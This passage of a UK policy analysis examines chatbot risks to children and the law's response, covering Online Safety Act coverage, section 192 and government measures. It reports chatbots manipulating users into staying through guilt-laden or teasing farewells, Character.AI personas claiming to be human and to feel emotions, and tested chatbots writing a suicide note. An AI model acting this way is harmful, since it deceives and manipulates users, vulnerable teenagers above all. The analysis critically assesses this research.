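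CCDH's results differ from Northeastern's partly because of how CCDH scores responses. It counts a response as harmful if it contains enabling information, even if it also includes a warning and a crisis line, and its totals combine all three subjects. CCDH still obtained a goodbye note addressed to a teenager's parents, so the protection around suicide has gaps.

The 2026 test also covered parental alerts, which did not exist when CCDH ran its first test. Each teenage account had a linked adult account. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm. Four accounts are too few to compare countries, but they show that a parent can't rely on the alerts. OpenAI has said it will also notify parents about conversations involving disordered eating, according to Common Sense Media's *What we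 still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

When the foundation repeated its claim about basic safeguards in May 2026, the claim was already too broad for the best-known chatbots on the subject the charity cares about most. The claim may still be true of smaller apps, which these tests mostly left out. The foundation's narrower warning, that safeguards can fail as a conversation goes on, has held up better.

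### Keeping users talking

The foundation's best evidence is on design that prolongs use, because the Harvard paper did test that point. De Freitas and colleagues examined six companion apps, most of which sell friendship or romance with a persona chatbot. They had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, play the user in 200 short conversations on each app. Each conversation ended with a stock farewell, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

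On five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, such as complaints about being left or hints that there was something still to tell. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 per cent. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, which suggests that companies can build companion apps without them.

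To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The other four manipulative replies drew between 0.9 and 1.6 messages on average.

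People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the farewell, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. "Manipulation" is therefore a fair word, even though people stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

The Molly Rose Foundation attributes the fourteenfold figure to experiments with 3,300 nationally representative US adults, wording it took from the paper's abstract. Those 3,300 adults were spread across three experiments, and the fourteenfold figure comes from the one whose sample the paper does not describe as representative. A second experiment, with a representative sample, repeated the "one more thing" reply and again found a large effect. In the third, people only read an exchange and gave their opinions.

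The bigger difficulty is that participants were in their forties on average, and De Freitas and colleagues leave both adolescents and psychological harm to future research. The foundation still cites the paper as evidence that children spend extended periods on companion apps. The foundation's most direct evidence about young people is a study of Reddit posts in which teenagers described lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships after heavy use. These are real users, but people who write online about a problem are more likely than most to have one.

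The foundation also gives "would you like me to do x?" as an example of a manipulative farewell. General assistants such as ChatGPT tend to end answers this way, but the Harvard researchers deliberately left them out. CCDH's figures are more relevant. It found follow-up prompts 99 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 9 per cent with GPT-4. Offering more help is harmless after a question about homework, but much less so after one about self-harm.

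The foundation calls all this deliberate, citing a report that OpenAI told staff in late 2025 to increase daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. A growth target gives a company a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the farewells. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether developers wrote this behaviour in or it emerged from training.

### Children's trust

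The foundation draws on University of Cambridge research about an "empathy gap" to support its concern about misplaced trust. Chatbots handle abstract, emotional or unpredictable conversations badly, but children may trust them even then, because children are more likely than adults to see chatbots as nearly human and to believe them.

Surveys of young people support the part of this claim about children. In a UK Safer Internet Centre survey cited by the foundation, 14 per cent of teenagers said they use AI to discuss things they can't talk about with anyone else, and 41 per cent said they think people their age rely heavily on AI for emotional support. The second figure reflects teenagers' impressions of their peers. American research by Common Sense Media, reported in The Independent, found 13- and 14-year-olds significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.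 None of these figures measures how often trusting a chatbot led to a bad decision.

Some chatbot products encourage users to think of them as human. In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law academic at the University of Leicester, asked Character.AI personas whether they were human. She writes in *The Ticker Tape* that one laughed and said yes, and that an imitation of Oscar Wilde claimed to feel pain and joy. An adult who asks that question probably knows the answer, but a lonely 13-year-old might not.

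The foundation accepts that chatbots could be good for children, particularly if companies make them safe and age-appropriate. It would allow a "walled garden" version for under-16s, and would let chatbots discuss mental health in clearly defined therapeutic uses. It offers little evidence for these benefits, since nearly all the studies it cites on the advantages of being online are about social media and online communities. De Freitas and colleagues cite more specific evidence, their own earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness. Confiding in a chatbot may be a first step towards help for some of the 14 per cent who tell it what they tell nobody else, but it may stop others from ever asking a person.

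### What is new since the case against social media

Burrows has made much of this argument since his time at the NSPCC. The roadmap treats online harm as "first and foremost an issue of product safety". He says Meta released its chatbots too early and repaired them only after bad press, complaints he had long made about social networks. The foundation also blames the same business model, in which companies earn more the longer people stay.

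It is also willing to act before the science is settled. Officials in Virginia took a similar position after reviewing the research, concluding that the evidence was still developing but that the observable risks justified legislation, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). They added that AI companies had not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily.

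The source of the harm is different, however, because a chatbot writes its own reply to what a user has just typed, whereas other people made the posts that Instagram recommended to Molly Russell. Burrows's old distinction between freedom of expression and freedom of reach hardly applies to chatbots, because only one person sees the reply. A single bad answer at the wrong moment could also be enough to cause harm, whereas the danger in the foundation's social media research depended on volume.

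These conversations are also harder for outsiders to study. Researchers can open an account and watch what TikTok recommends, but only the teenager and the company can see what a real teenager confides to a chatbot. In May 2026 the foundation objected to a new "Incognito mode" for AI conversations on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, which it said would prevent Meta, the police and coroners from reading them after a child's death. Ian Russell's long wait for his daughter's data explains why it objected so strongly. The objection also raises the same issue as Burrows's earlier argument over encryption, since a teenager may have good reasons for wanting these conversations especially to stay private.

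## What has he asked UK law to do about chatbots, and what has the government done?

Burrows and the Molly Rose Foundation want the Online Safety Act to apply to AI chatbots much more fully than it does now. Whether the Act covers a chatbot currently depends on how the service works, so it may cover only one of two chatbots that give a child the same dangerous answer.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

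A website where users can build chatbots and share them with other users is a user-to-user service under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed the discovery of chatbots imitating two dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. It treats everything a user-made chatbot on such a site writes as user-generated content, even though no user typed the words. The Act's duties on risk therefore apply to the company running the site, which must also give people an easy way to report harmful material. None of these duties was in force when the imitations appeared, and companies had until mid-March 2025 to finish their first assessments of illegal harms.

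Now suppose a company builds its own chatbot friend and offers it as an app. The same 14-year-old talks to it, and no other user can see or join the conversation. The chatbot doesn't look anything up online and can't generate pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. This app meets all three conditions, so Ofcom could do nothing under the Act if it encouraged the child to self-harm, although the same reply on the first site would be covered.

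The result would change if the app added a group chat, which would make it a user-to-user service, or live web results, which would make it a search service. If the child posted the chatbot's reply on Instagram, Instagram would have to treat it like any other post. The same applies to the fake nude images that people made with Grok and shared on X.

The gap is therefore narrower than the phrase "unregulated chatbots" suggests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in July 2026 that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. It did not list them, but under Ofcom's interpretation the Act would cover an assistant that can search the web, as ChatGPT can. The services left out are probably mostly apps built around private conversation, which include some of the companion chatbots that worry the foundation most.

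In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a peer complained that some companies treated generative AI as a search service under the Act while others argued that it was not one.

### The foundation's four proposals

In its February 2026 roadmap, the foundation called on the government and Ofcom to confirm that the Act covers chatbots, arguing that uncertainty had let preventable harm continue. According to the foundation, Ofcom had said in discussions with the charity that it wanted to keep "tactical ambiguity" about whether and how the Act applied. The foundation is the only source for that remark. Ofcom had published its three conditions two months before the roadmap, and they were fairly clear. Covering stand-alone apps would require changing the law, not just clarifying it.

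The foundation's boldest proposal is a presumptive ban on offering persona chatbots to under-16s. A company could lift the ban for its own product by showing that it meets high standards of safety and wellbeing. This is closer to how regulators treat medicines than how they treat apps, because the company has to prove its case before children use the product. The foundation argues that many of these chatbots, as currently designed, are high-risk products unsuitable for children. It asks for "the highest possible standards of safety testing" but doesn't say what a company would have to show or what would count as a pass.

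The foundation also wants persona chatbots to become Category 1 services, the Act's most heavily regulated tier. It argues that their addictive and manipulative features justify this whatever their size, and complains that Ofcom has so far considered only size. But ministers set the thresholds in regulations, on Ofcom's advice, so Ofcom could not make the change alone. The tier is also only open to user-to-user services, so a stand-alone companion app could not enter it under the present law. Several of the extra duties, such as giving adults more control over what they see and protecting journalism, would do little for a teenager confiding in a chatbot. This looks like the least useful of the four proposals unless Parliament rewrites the category's duties.

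### Does a chatbot need a guilty mind?

The remaining proposal would let a chatbot's output trigger the illegal content duties. It is based on an argument about section 192 of the Act, which governs how companies decide whether content is illegal.

Under section 192(6), a company must have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental elements, and no reasonable grounds to think that a defence would succeed. Encouraging suicide, for example, is a crime only if the person intends to encourage it. The foundation says there is a presumption that a chatbot cannot meet this test. The same message could then be illegal if a person wrote it but legal if a chatbot did, and the company would have to deal only with the person's message.

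The roadmap leaves out the next subsection, section 192(7) of the Act, which covers content generated by "a bot or other automated tool". The company must apply the test to the person who controls the bot, if the company knows who that is, or otherwise to the person who may be assumed to control it. Parliament had therefore considered bots, and their output can be illegal even though software has no intentions.

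The subsection works adequately for someone who programs a bot to post threats, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that composes a new reply for every user. The company running the chatbot did not choose the words and would usually object to them, and the user who created the persona may never see the conversation. If that user had instructed the persona to urge people to hurt themselves, the intention would be easy to infer. But in an ordinary case, where a chatbot gradually starts agreeing with a suicidal teenager, nobody may have the state of mind the offence requires. So the foundation's conclusion is mostly right, although the reason it gives is incomplete.

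The problem is also smaller for children than the roadmap implies. A company has to consider mental elements, such as intent, when it judges whether something is illegal content or a fraudulent advertisement. The separate duties on legal but harmful material do not involve that test, so a chatbot service already covered by the Act must protect children from such material whatever anyone intended.

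### The promise to close the gap

On 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to make all chatbot providers comply with the illegal content duties. The UK government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026) called the existing position a loophole and announced a consultation that would consider restricting children's use of chatbots.

In a statement included in the press release, Burrows strongly welcomed the government's ambition and said families could see improvements within months, including action against high-risk chatbots. He called the announcement a "welcome downpayment", but said Starmer must go further and commit to a new Online Safety Act.

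Chris Sherwood of the NSPCC, quoted in the same release, also welcomed the plans and wanted AI tools to stop harmful content at the source. He put more emphasis than Burrows on promptly delivering the measures already proposed, which he thought would protect children far better than a blanket social media ban. He also wanted children's experiences to guide the decisions. Of the two, only Burrows asked for another Act.

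Sherwood said that much of the package mirrored what the NSPCC had been pressing for, which limits how much credit the Molly Rose Foundation can take. Baroness Kidron and three other peers had also proposed an amendment to the *Crime and Policing Bill* that would have made AI providers assess whether people could use their services to create child abuse images. Public anger over Grok had meanwhile given ministers their own reason to act.

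Some peers wanted to go further than the government, which preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. On 18 March the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. In April MPs rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. But two law firms, Wiggin and Clyde & Co (*The Crime and Policing Act 2026*), say the finished Act makes it an offence to make available a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. If they are right, a narrower version of the offence presumably survived the Commons vote.

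The Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act both became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets them restrict the online services and features that companies offer to children. Neither power puts a new duty on a chatbot company until ministers make regulations.

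Regulations are quicker to pass than a new Act, but MPs can normally only accept or reject them as a whole. The power over AI-generated content allows regulations to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for that purpose. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers. The new Act that Burrows prefers would meet this objection, but it would take longer, and he has complained about delay for years.

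The government's promise has a further weakness because it covers only illegal content. If ministers did no more than keep it, the company behind the stand-alone app would have to deal with messages that amount to crimes, where the chatbot's lack of intention causes problems. The company would still have no duty to protect children from legal but harmful messages, where intention is irrelevant. For a 14-year-old talking to a chatbot about self-harm, the duties to protect children matter more. Ministers could extend those duties too, or write regulations that settle whose intention counts when a chatbot composes the words.

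The loophole was still open in July, when the government said it would "act swiftly" to close it. On 8 October the House of Commons Library's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. The foundation's requests on coverage and illegal content have therefore been partly met. Ministers have accepted the principle and now have a power to act on it, but eight months after Burrows spoke of improvements "within months", the Act's scope had not changed.

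The government moved a little faster on another improvement he mentioned in February, protection for girls coerced into sending nude photographs. In September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told MPs that proposals from Apple and Google did not meet the scale of the crisis, and committed the government to legislation on children's devices, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). The roadmap had asked for a legal requirement of this kind. But Nandy said she would reconsider whether a law was necessary if the companies produced solutions first.

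### Romantic and human-like chatbots

The government made its main decisions on children's use of chatbots in June and July. Under-18s will not be able to use services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships, which ministers call "romantic companion" chatbots. Children will still be able to use general-purpose chatbots, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to reach any feature that enables sexually explicit conversation or role-play.

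The government based this partly on accounts from children. The NSPCC had sent it one drawn from Childline, the charity's helpline, in which a 13-year-old girl said characters in an AI app sometimes became quite sexual. She had seen more explicit material elsewhere online, but role-playing felt "more real".

The government has gone further than the roadmap on sexual chatbots, for which the roadmap proposed an age limit of 16 and would have let companies earn an exemption. It has done much less about other personas. A chatbot that acts as a child's best friend and never mentions sex remains legal for a 12-year-old. The government has therefore only partly met the call for a presumptive ban, leaving out the part closest to the foundation's concern with emotional dependence and suicide.

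In their July response, ministers accept that such friendships carry risks and can affect children's social and emotional development. Of those who answered the full consultation, 80 per cent saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68 per cent of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the version for young people. The government plans to make chatbots introduce regular breaks for everyone under 18. Experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner, will advise it on how long and how frequent the breaks should be.

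The case for breaks is based on worries people expressed in the consultation, and the government cites no trial of breaks on chatbots. Breaks could plausibly help a child who loses track of time. But they don't change what the chatbot says when the child returns, and a companion app that sends messages pleading with users not to leave could also send them before a compulsory break.

The department promised to work with regulators against harmful mental health advice from chatbots, and said it might ban children from certain chatbots if other measures failed. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can already act on chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. It would find it harder to act on a companion chatbot that makes no such claim, even if a depressed teenager talks to it every night.

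The June and July plans do not make persona chatbots Category 1 services, so that proposal is unmet.

### Objections to restricting chatbots

Children could lose something they value. In the department's June progress statement, a 15-year-old with dyslexia says that without a chatbot she would struggle and her self-esteem would suffer. Other respondents said children liked having an accessible way to talk about their feelings without being judged. The foundation uses this kind of argument against the social media ban. Its chatbot proposal is more limited than the ban because it would leave general assistants available, but a lonely 15-year-old might miss a chatbot persona at least as much as an Instagram account.

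The foundation's warning that bans push children towards other risky services applies here too. A teenager who loses a persona on a well-known app may find one on an obscure site whose owners are unaware of Ofcom. The chance to lift the ban by passing safety tests gives responsible companies a reason to improve, but not companies that intend to ignore British law. By the foundation's reasoning, the social media ban could also send more under-16s to chatbots from May 2027, possibly before the new chatbot rules are ready.

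An age limit requires a way to tell who is a child, and children are good at getting round simple checks. The government cites research by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, in which 32 per cent of children admitted bypassing age checks, most often with a false date of birth. Stronger checks require adults to prove their age too. People tell companion chatbots things they might tell nobody else, so linking those conversations to an identity document or a face scan carries a privacy risk. The government has limited this burden by requiring proof of age on general-purpose chatbots only for sexual features. That leaves it unclear how a chatbot would impose compulsory breaks on under-18s, since it needs some idea of which users are under 18. It might rely on the age users give, which a child can falsify.

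The NSPCC told the government that banning children from using virtual private networks, which hide users' locations and can help them evade age checks, would remove useful privacy protections without making children meaningfully safer. The government decided against a ban.

Defining a persona may be the hardest part. An app that offers a named girlfriend is an easy case, but a general assistant may also have a name, a warm voice and a memory of earlier conversations, and it can play a character when a user asks. A broad definition would cover homework helpers and the language tutors that the government regards as beneficial, but a company could avoid a narrow one by removing the character's name and keeping everything else.

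Australia's lower house amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill so that services would have to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment, from the independent MP Kate Chaney, does not stop children using chatbots. Its focus on behaviour gets closer to the harm than a test based on whether a chatbot has a human name, though a regulator would still have to distinguish encouraging dependence from being pleasant company.

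British ministers will exempt chatbots typically used in business and customer service. They will leave the detailed definitions to regulations, which they promised to introduce within a year of the July response. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that some turn to them for companionship.
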